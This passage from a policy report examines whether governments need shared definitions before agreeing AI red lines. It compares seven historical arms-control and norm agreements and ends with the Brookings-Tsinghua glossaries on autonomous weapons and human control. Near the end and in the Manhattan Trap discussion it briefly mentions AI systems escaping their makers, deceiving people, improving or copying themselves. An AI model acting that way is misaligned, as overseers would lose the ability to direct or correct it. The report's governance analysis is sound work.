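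When crossing the line is worth little, the agreement can hold even if its wording is loose. With a payoff of 3, the parties need a careful definition at 80% confidence, but at 70% the agreement would fail even with a perfect definition, and they would do better to work on trust or inspection. Both camps could therefore be right about different red lines.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that no government gains by cheating a partner who complies. If a government received 5 for crossing the red line alone, the example would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would do better to cross the line no matter what it expected the other to do, so no amount of confidence in the other would help.

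*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that an AI research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it, and that the side that cheats gains an edge. A signed limit would therefore restrain only the side that honours it. R Street supports continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline, but does not want the United States to sign anything enforceable.

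R Street's evidence comes from two older agreements, a naval treaty that Japan openly abandoned and a ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union secretly violated. Japan left the naval treaty even though it set limits in tons, the kind of very clear measure that R Street says AI lacks. If R Street is right about the gains from cheating, better vocabulary would not make an agreement safe to sign.

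*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes those gains for one kind of AI. It models a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the stag hunt. The winner might lose control of what it built, so each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. The argument is fairly persuasive for systems that could escape their makers, but it does not extend easily to a cyber weapon that works as intended, because a government could cheat with one and keep the benefit.

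Researchers have also begun to answer R Street on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on secret violations, but still expects verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) turns broad goals into checkable rules on models, data and code, and adds whistleblower programmes. But these methods may be ready before governments allow anyone to use them. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty.

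The designers of an agreement can also try to change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) advises them to look for the version under which defecting first least increases a state's chance of winning the race. A limit would be more stable if breaking it gave the cheater a lead of only a few weeks rather than a year.

In the example the governments also meet only once. Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In his version, each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and one strategy is to cooperate until the other player cheats and never again after that. Two players who do this can expect 7.5 points each, while someone who cheats from the start against one of them can expect 7. However, a partner who never forgives will also punish an honest misreading. Governments that expect to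 deal with each other for years therefore need either clear terms or a quick way to explain themselves.

Trust is harder to sustain with more parties. If A has ten partners who are each 97% likely to comply, the chance that all ten comply is about 74%. If the agreement fails whenever anyone crosses the line, that is just below the chance A needs.

Finally, complying alone may be worth more than 0. A government that keeps AI away from its nuclear launch decisions is less likely to start a war by accident, whatever its rival does, so it can make that promise without much confidence in the rival. But a state that alone keeps a limit on training the most powerful models may fall behind.

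### Learning by negotiating

Supporters of early agreement expect negotiation itself to produce the shared vocabulary and specialists that governments lack. Wilkinson and colleagues, though pessimistic about treaties, agree that multilateral meetings help to provide common language. Governments can also leave details for later, as in a framework convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts many details in annexes. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection separately with the IAEA.

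Meetings may produce the wrong vocabulary, though. Existing AI principles and summit declarations supply "vocabulary without obligation", as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* puts it. National law is not much more help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where the jurisdictions prohibit anything in general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses. The international debate on red lines is largely about what systems can do. Negotiators would therefore struggle to find national practice to borrow from on the most severe dangers.

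The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes that governments and companies first agree to slow down, then use the delay to build verification, independent assessment and shared monitoring of incidents. But each side would want to check that the other had slowed down, which requires some of the verification they would use the delay to build. A voluntary pause by companies might avoid this problem for a while if outsiders could see enough of what the companies were doing.

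MacCarthy and Schonander propose a much more modest start in their Brookings commentary of July 2026. They recommend regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a danger, and might then act in parallel with the other, but the two would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the parties to aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", and would discuss red lines only after the exchanges had restored some trust.

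This approach avoids the risk of complying alone, because neither government promises anything it would not do anyway. For the same reason, it cannot produce a limit worth keeping only if the other side keeps it too. MacCarthy and Schonander also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, because an earlier meeting went badly when American specialists met Chinese foreign policy officials.

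In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Scott Singer would begin talks with how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this with crash tests for cars, but admits that AI tests are immature and that a model can change after its release. Testing is a promising place to start because a shared test can substitute for a shared definition. Two governments that cannot agree on what "substantial help" with a biological weapon means might still agree that a model must not exceed a certain score on a test.

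But Singer also says the governments should limit what they share, including specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. They may therefore find it hardest to build a common test for some of the red lines that need one most. However, Singer thinks conditions have improved since 2024, because Chinese developers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

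Role-playing games offer a little support for preparing first. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and eventually agreed treaties with strict verification. The result partly reflects the beliefs about AI that the designers built into the rules, and real governments may not have years to build trust.

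### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that patient talks will be enough. They think governments have failed to agree because the main players want different things, and that better summits or clearer principles will not change this. Rapid progress may be possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They point to the Chernobyl disaster, after which states accepted nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

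They advise officials to draft agreements now and keep them ready, as the United States and others did with an amendment on refrigerant gases years before states adopted it in 2016. Governments would settle the main obligations and the technical and political language in the draft, and could leave enforcement and the sharing of costs until later.

The Chatham House paper also proposes a different use for red lines, as triggers for emergency procedures. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, the breach would activate an agreed system for reporting the threat. Such a trigger probably needs clearer wording than a declaration of principle, since officials would have only hours to decide whether somebody had crossed the line.

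The same paper acknowledges that crises don't reliably lead to international agreement. COVID-19 was global and urgent, but governments argued over its origin, blamed each other and built little that lasted. Crises help more when their cause is clear and they harm all the major powers alike. If a Chinese model disabled American hospitals, Washington might well respond with sanctions rather than new rules.

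Events since the paper came out in March 2026 only partly fit its forecast. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of US-China talks to a warning rather than a disaster: Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found the leaders' September call promising, but "just a call to action". In December, Alex Krasodomski (2026), who co-wrote the March paper, suggested in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, and added that it would need the United States and China. Governments have evidently begun to prepare without a catastrophe, but they have not yet accepted the binding limits that Wilkinson and colleagues thought would require one.

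### What argument alone cannot settle

Nobody can work out from first principles what a government would gain by crossing a particular line. R Street and *The Manhattan Trap* reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume different payoffs.

The invented example has the same limitation. It shows what rate of misreading an agreement can tolerate, but not how often honest governments would misread a real red line or whether they could resolve the misunderstanding after signing.

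Experts who cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons describe its negotiation differently. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, because each already accepted the policy. Sullivan, who served in the administration that negotiated it, emphasises Chinese suspicion of American proposals and Russia's opposition to similar language elsewhere. Neither account mentions a dispute over what "human control" meant. But both are American, and the drafts the two sides exchanged would be better evidence.

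## Past agreements made with and without settled terms

The drafts of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons are still secret, but for older agreements historians have treaty texts, voting records and sometimes transcripts of the leaders' discussions. Seven of these agreements are useful to compare: the Washington-Moscow hotline (1963), the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), SALT I (1972), the protocol on blinding laser weapons (1995), the UN declaration on human cloning (2005) and the UN's eleven norms on state conduct in cyberspace (2015). They differ in how fully the parties had defined their terms, who negotiated for them, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened afterwards.

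### The hotline

On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet delegates to a disarmament conference in Geneva agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals for use "in time of emergency". They did not define an emergency. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had only given the example of a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. The delegates described the equipment much more exactly, including a transatlantic cable and a backup radio circuit.

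President Kennedy (1963) called the hotline between Washington and Moscow a "limited but practical step", and it lasted. The two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, as the summary *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* notes, and expanded the link again in 1984. Each side could check that the hotline worked by sending a test message.

The hotline is a common model for an AI incident channel, and it suggests that governments can open such a channel before they agree on categories of incident. But using a hotline too readily does little harm, so neither side had much reason to argue about what "emergency" meant. The agreement is also weak evidence about red lines because it prohibits nothing.

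### A treaty on outer space that does not say where space begins

The Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit and from claiming the Moon or any other part of outer space as their territory, but it never defines outer space.

The drafters worked in the legal subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which had been discussing space law for several years. They could leave the boundary of outer space undefined because nearly every real object was clearly on one side or the other. Few aircraft could fly above about 30 kilometres, and a satellite much below 150 kilometres soon falls back to Earth. The ban on weapons also depends mainly on whether an object is in orbit, which other countries can observe with radar and telescopes.

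Even "in orbit" left a gap. In November 1967, a month after the treaty entered into force, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was developing a missile that would enter a low orbit and brake before circling the Earth once. He did not consider this a violation, because the weapon would not complete an orbit. The two governments did not agree an explicit ban on such missiles until 1979.

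The Outer Space Treaty does not say where outer space begins, and this led to a dispute in 1976. A group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, arguing partly that the treaty had no valid definition of outer space. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays over the same point on the ground. Other governments rejected the claim and went on launching satellites.

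Governments are still discussing how to define outer space. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), the UN space office's programme for the subcommittee's April meeting, includes an event to mark the topic's sixtieth year on the agenda. Without a definition, the subcommittee still helped prepare four more space treaties after the Outer Space Treaty, which now has 115 parties.

Verification has been a bigger worry. Parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon, but the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite before launch. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, and vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. Setting the boundary of space at 100 kilometres would not have settled this dispute, which was about what the satellite would carry.

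The drafters' omission was harmless because no cases fell between what was clearly allowed and what was clearly banned. Some AI red lines do have such cases. The Athens participants could find no natural limit for self-improvement, for example, so a vague boundary on it would cause disputes from the first day.

### The "heavy" missile in SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) left a much more important term unsettled. American and Soviet delegations, supported by specialist staff, began negotiating in November 1969, and the United States had set up a verification panel before the talks began. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles.

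The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. It also barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it defined neither term. American officials cared about this ban because a bigger missile could carry more or larger warheads and might destroy American missiles in their silos.

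The negotiators could be precise when both sides wanted to be. They defined an intercontinental missile as one able to fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. They allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950.

They also agreed that silos would not be "significantly increased" in size. During the Moscow summit the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered "substantially" instead and presented it as a concession. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, was exasperated because the Soviet side had proposed "significantly" the day before and he had already cleared it with the rest of the government. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger then asked whether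 the Soviet side would accept a figure of 10–15%, and Gromyko replied that in general it would, which made the choice of adverb fairly unimportant.

The figure was itself ambiguous because it applied to a silo's "dimensions". Widening a cylindrical silo by 15% without changing its depth increases its volume by about 32%. Deepening it by 15% as well brings the increase to about 52%. The SALT II treaty of 1979, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limits the increase to 32% of the original internal volume.

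A limit on silos did not settle how big a missile could be. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," Brezhnev told the Americans irritably, in a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Kissinger answered that it was more complicated. A new missile could be much larger than the old one if the old one had not filled its silo.

The Americans therefore wanted a numerical definition of a heavy missile, and the Soviet delegation rejected every version. A week before the signing, with the definition still unsettled, Kissinger (1972) cabled the American negotiators that Moscow was complaining about their slowness and that Nixon wanted a final agreement by 24 May. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, agreed to put the American view on record without Soviet consent, as he told Washington in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972).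 The United States declared that it regretted the lack of a common definition and would regard as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service.

Brezhnev had objected to unilateral statements when the leaders discussed silos. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the warning that such a statement would look like "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington".

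By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50% more volume than its earlier light missile, the SS-11. American officials complained. Soviet officials replied that the SALT agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the parties had dealt with the matter in 1972. A Defense Department paper of January 1976 found no violation of the ban on conversion. *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), the White House memorandum that accompanied the paper, noted President Gerald Ford's view that it might "answer responsible critics". But *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article in the CIA's declassified files, called the SS-19 an obvious circumvention.

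The Soviet delegation understood the American definition but refused it, presumably because it wanted to keep room for larger missiles. Even *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that distrusted the whole process, attributes the refusal to Soviet strategic interests and not to a "lack of Soviet comprehension". Moscow accepted a definition in SALT II, after it had deployed the SS-19. That definition was based on a missile's launch weight and the weight it could carry, and it classed the SS-19 as light.

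The rest of the agreement worked fairly well. Both sides could count launchers with satellites and other "national technical means", and each had promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. They also created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss anything ambiguous. In 1973 American intelligence noticed new Soviet silos, which would have broken the freeze if they were meant for missiles. Moscow said they were launch-control posts, and Washington eventually concluded that they probably were, though it still worried that Soviet engineers might convert them. In February 1975 the Americans asked about an air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in tests, and detected no more of this activity after the end of the month.

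By September 1979 the commission had held fifteen sessions and begun a sixteenth. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, credited much of its success to its privacy, which let the two sides speak candidly. Much of this working relationship developed after the signing, and the five recognised nuclear powers did not publish a joint glossary until 2015.

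### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature six weeks before SALT I. The World Health Organization had published a definition of biological agents in 1970, but the convention does not define the items it prohibits, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The drafters used a test of purpose instead. States may not keep biological agents or toxins of "types and quantities" that have no justification for protective or peaceful use, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. This wording covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. Its weakness is that the legality of the same flask can depend on whether it is in a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme.

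Disarmament specialists negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's legal note on the convention for the UN. But the Soviet Union had agreed to the treaty only on the condition that it included no provisions for verification, and the United States and Britain had conceded this.

The Soviet Union then broke the convention on a huge scale. From 1973 its Biopreparat network turned smallpox and Marburg virus into weapons at sites that were supposed to develop vaccines, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) describes. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed people nearby, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Weaponised smallpox would have been illegal under any plausible definition, so inspectors might have stopped the programme but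 clearer terms would not have.

The loose wording caused trouble later. In the 1990s the United States paid to help dismantle the former Soviet biological weapons programme. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* explains that this work was harder to define than its nuclear equivalent because the convention did not specify what to destroy or reduce. The Russian defence ministry also refused visits to its own biological sites, though it might have done so even if the convention had been clearer.

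At the other extreme, the protocol on blinding lasers defines its key term with a number. States adopted it in October 1995 as an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is also the forum for talks on autonomous weapons. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as a seriously disabling and incurable loss of vision, equivalent to eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that someone with normal sight can make out at 200 feet. The Red Cross had laid the groundwork since 1989 through meetings of eye doctors, laser experts and military lawyers.

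The protocol has no inspectors, yet there are no confirmed reports since then of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in war. The definition probably helped, because weapons designers can tell what they have to avoid. But governments also gave up very little, because the protocol does not cover lasers that blind somebody by accident, and armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. A state that gave up germ weapons in 1972 and trusted its rival to do the same took a much bigger risk.

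### The cloning talks

Governments negotiating over human cloning began with clear scientific terms and still failed to agree a treaty. In the usual technique, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a cell from an adult's body. If the egg develops into an early embryo, implanting it in a uterus to grow into a baby is called reproductive cloning. Using it to grow stem cells for research or treatment is called therapeutic cloning. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, quotes this explanation from an international panel of science academies, which sent it to the chairman of the UN's legal committee in 2003.

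In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only reproductive cloning. Nearly every government wanted that ban. The Council of Europe had already adopted one in 1998, which defined a "genetically identical" human being as one who shares the same set of nuclear genes with another.

Costa Rica, the United States and others then insisted on banning therapeutic cloning too, because it destroys embryos. By 2004 more than 60 states were sponsoring a mandate to negotiate a total ban, and more than 20 a mandate to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning only. Some delegates suggested letting each country define "human being" for itself, as the Council of Europe does. Supporters of the total ban refused because they understood that this would allow Britain or China to continue the research they wanted to stop.

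The two camps settled for a declaration with no legal force. It asks states to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Belgium tried to replace the paragraph on cloning in committee and lost by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions (UN Information Service, 2005). On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

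McCook reported in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that a diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous. The text does not define when life begins. The delegates' explanations of their votes, in the United Nations press release, show how little they had settled. Britain voted against the text because the words "human life" could imply a total ban. South Africa abstained and read the same text as permitting therapeutic cloning, which it considered a way of protecting human life. China, India and South Korea said that their policies would stay the same. Singapore's delegate said that states still unanimously supported a ban on reproductive cloning, and complained that others had hijacked the initiative.

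Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons seems to fit the start of the cloning talks. Governments opposed cloning babies for many reasons, including the danger to the child. But their reasons determined how far they wanted the ban to go. A government worried about the child's safety could accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but one that regarded the embryo as a human life wanted a wider ban.

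Supporters of AI red lines could make the same mistake. Most governments might accept a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but the ban could fail if some of them refused to sign unless it also covered all autonomous weapons.

### Cybersecurity and information security

The cyberspace norms are the closest of the seven to AI, because they concern software and the main powers disagreed about what to call the subject. Western governments talk about "cybersecurity", by which they mean protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the content that travels over those networks. On that view, a foreign news site or a protest organised online can be a security threat. In 2011 the two countries, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct that affirmed each state's right to protect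 its "information space" from disturbances, some of which many Western officials would call free speech.

This dispute was about censorship as well as words, and it helped prevent the first UN expert group on the subject from producing a report in 2005. Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the second group produced a report in 2010 that noted a "lack of shared understanding" about norms.

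Five years later, experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms. The UN's *Information Security Fact Sheet* (2015) lists American, Russian and Chinese experts in the group. Three choices seem to have made agreement possible. The experts wrote about "information and communications technologies", a term that belonged to neither side. They focused on particular acts and targets, agreeing, for example, that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. And they made the norms voluntary, so that no government gave up its legal position. The General Assembly then called on all states, without a vote, to be guided by the norms.

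The experts did not define critical infrastructure, and years later delegates were still arguing that it should include hospitals, elections or the core systems of the internet. The norm on infrastructure condemns a state's activity only if it is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what international law requires in cyberspace.

Governments seem to have kept the norms badly. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Moscow denied. Kastelic found no state on record as openly opposing the norms, but many governments, including those of Ukraine, the United States, Russia and China, cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as examples of states ignoring them.

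A more exact account is hard to give because states have not agreed on how to establish who carried out an attack. Some name the culprit on their own authority. Others, including China and Pakistan, want an impartial international body to decide, and Russia has demanded "undisputable technical facts". A government accused of breaking a norm can therefore deny responsibility for the attack without disputing the norm.

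From 2021 to 2025 a working group open to all states tried to develop the norms further. Delegations spoke about them more than 800 times but did not agree on any new ones. Most wanted to carry out the existing norms first, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted a treaty. A few delegations, including Iran's and Cuba's, suggested negotiating common definitions of technical terms. Iran and Cuba later opposed a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice. They may have been stalling, though they had also consistently argued that voluntary rules were inadequate.

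A lack of skilled people made some difference. The 2015 experts warned that developing countries might be unable to carry out the measures until they acquired "adequate capacity" (text reproduced in Brown University's *2015 GGE Norms*). This shortage made it harder to apply norms that states had already accepted, but it does not explain the attacks by countries with very capable cyber forces.

### The seven agreements compared

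| Agreement | Terms at signing | Specialist negotiators | Ability to check compliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | "Emergency" undefined, equipment specified | Yes | Yes, with test messages | In use by 1967, upgraded later |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | "Outer space" undefined | Yes | Partial: orbits visible, cargo not | No confirmed nuclear weapon in orbit, boundary still open |
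| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Agents undefined, test of purpose | Yes | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
| SALT I (1972) | Range and ceilings defined, "heavy" undefined | Yes | Yes for launchers, by satellite | Freeze largely held, dispute over the SS-19 |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | "Permanent blindness" defined | Yes | No inspections | No confirmed use in war |
| Human cloning (2005) | Scientific terms clear, "human life" undefined | Lawyers, with advice from scientists | No | No treaty, national policies unchanged |
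| Cyberspace norms (2015) | "Critical infrastructure" undefined | Yes, from 20 countries | No agreed method | Repeated accusations of breaches |

In six of the seven cases, governments adopted a text with an important term still unsettled, so they do not always have to settle their vocabulary first. The cloning talks show that good definitions do not produce a treaty when governments want different things.

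Open terms still did some harm, little when neither side wanted to exploit them, as with the edge of space, and more when one side had a weapon that the loose wording allowed, as with the SS-19. The parties defined the number of launchers and the meaning of permanent blindness most exactly, and the limits that relied on those definitions are among the ones they kept best. This may support preparing first, but governments may also write exact definitions mainly for limits they already intend to keep, in which case the precision is more a sign of agreement than a cause of it.

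The comparison is much less useful on the lack of AI diplomats. Specialists of some kind supported every one of these agreements, so none of them can show whether governments could have reached them without specialists.

### How far the analogy goes

Seven hand-picked cases cannot support a statistical conclusion, and a different selection might suggest a different answer. Including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, would strengthen the case for careful preparation. The convention has detailed lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023.

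All seven cases also ended with an adopted text, so the table leaves out any subject that governments abandoned early because they could not agree on what it was. The cases therefore show that governments can reach agreement without settled terms, but not how often they do.

AI is also harder to observe than most of these technologies. Missile silos and rocket launches are hard to hide, but a trained AI model is more like a biological laboratory, which people can use for harmless or harmful work without outsiders noticing. Of these agreements, the biological convention is the one a major party violated most seriously.

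The American and Soviet governments controlled the missiles they were limiting and could order their forces to stop, but private companies build most advanced AI. The nearest precedent is cyberspace, where private firms run most of the networks, but the eleven norms mainly concern what states do themselves.

How soon hard cases arise also matters. Governments have been able to discuss where space begins for sixty years because very little happens near that boundary. An AI red line with an undefined threshold might face its first hard case within months, when a company releases its next model.

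## How American and Chinese experts define the same AI terms

Since 2019, a group of American and Chinese experts has compared what each side means by terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "loss of control". They meet in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both sides have published their definitions, so anyone can check whether a hypothetical weapon or misbehaving AI system fits a term in one glossary but not the other.

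### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister in July 2019, and the two teams held their first round that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams. The two countries had little trust in each other, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The organisers feared that each side would build up military AI without knowing what the other intended.

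The teams kept the meetings private for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos about ways AI could fail. Meserole thought the memos were especially useful, because a government that believes its rival does not understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety itself. The experts could correct that impression without agreeing on definitions.

The American and Chinese experts found the lack of shared definitions a handicap. In February 2024, at the ninth round of talks in Munich, they discussed their first six terms, which included autonomy, lethality and autonomous weapons systems. But they had already reached some agreement on substance. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from April 2024, reports a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first glossaries appeared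 four months after that commentary.

Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, gave the "common glossary" much of the credit for the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The order of events makes this doubtful, at least as an explanation of the experts' own agreement. Each side had also written its own glossary, so the two did not share a common one.

By the middle of 2026 the teams had met 14 times, most recently in Munich that February.

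### Why each side wrote its own

The American and Chinese teams each published a glossary in August 2024, using almost the same list of 26 headings (Brookings, 2024; Tsinghua CISS, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, 2024). At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for risks from AI, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They published the definitions in March 2025 and added "loss of control" in January 2026.

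The teams chose to compare what their own governments' agencies had published rather than negotiate a single text, because they did not want a definition reduced to the minimum both sides could accept. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said in the webinar that the purpose was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. Separate entries also expose ambiguity that a compromise wording could hide.

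Neither glossary is official. The American experts drew on government publications where they could, but they do not present their definitions as authoritative and say that official policy will supersede them. Most of the Chinese authors work at universities. They include two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so they probably know how Chinese officers use the terms, but they cannot speak for the Chinese government.

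### Autonomous weapons

The American experts took their definition of an autonomous weapon from a Pentagon directive of January 2023. The definition covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override.

The Chinese experts give no equivalent one-sentence definition. They quote a working paper that China submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, which proposes dividing these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

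- Lethality: it carries enough force to kill.
- Full autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Irreversibility: nobody can stop it once it is active.
- Indiscriminate killing: it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

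An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

A munition that circles over a battlefield, picks out a tank and dives at it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it selects its own target, even if an operator watching on a screen can call it back. Because the operator can stop it, it is not an unacceptable weapon under the Chinese description.

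The two governments might still agree on whether an army may use this munition. The American definition only sets out which weapons the Pentagon calls autonomous, and the same directive allows commanders to use them with "appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the Chinese description sets out what states should ban. If officials overlooked this difference and signed a one-line promise to prohibit "autonomous weapons", an American official could think it covered the munition, while a Chinese official with the five features in mind would think it did not.

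The Chinese scheme has no category for a second munition, which searches for enemy radar stations and attacks the first one it finds. This munition does not kill indiscriminately and does not learn after launch, so it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon. But it does not count as acceptable either, because nobody can intervene once it is launched. China's paper does not say what states should do about a weapon that fits neither category.

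The unacceptable category may also be nearly empty. Read literally, the paper counts a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding an off switch. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could neither predict nor stop. The working paper openly gives one reason for drawing the category narrowly, which is that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". That reason reflects a military interest, which a clearer translation would not change.

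### Meaningful human control

Many proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would require "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term and attribute it to scholars. The same is largely true in the United States. The American glossary takes its definition from a paper by two researchers, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and the Pentagon's own phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

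The American experts' definition of control has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's designers have tested it and trained its operators so that people can control it effectively. The Chinese experts instead look for human confirmation at critical points in a mission, such as when the system verifies a target and just before it strikes.

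The same arrangement can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose an operator must approve every strike but has two seconds to do so and sees only a red square on a screen. This seems to satisfy the Chinese definition, because a human has confirmed each target, but it fails the American one, because the operator is not well informed.

A commander with good intelligence might send a thoroughly tested missile against a group of warships far from any civilian vessel, with the missile selecting which ship to hit. The commander made an informed and probably lawful decision, so this could count as meaningful human control under the American definition. It does not count under the Chinese definition, because nobody confirmed the particular target before the strike.

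The experts may agree more than their glossaries suggest. Sun Chenghao, who co-wrote the Chinese glossary, later complained that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight. Sun made this point in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in a joint article by members of both delegations, led by Sisson, and wanted armies to be able to demonstrate that human control was real. The operator with two seconds would presumably fail Sun's test too. A joint definition could require both confirmation of each target and enough time and information to refuse, though a government that wanted to use the anti-ship missile would have good reason to reject it.

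### Loss of control

Loss of control is the most important term for red lines on how AI systems behave. American experts define it as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The causes they mention include misalignment, meaning the system has goals its makers did not intend, and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

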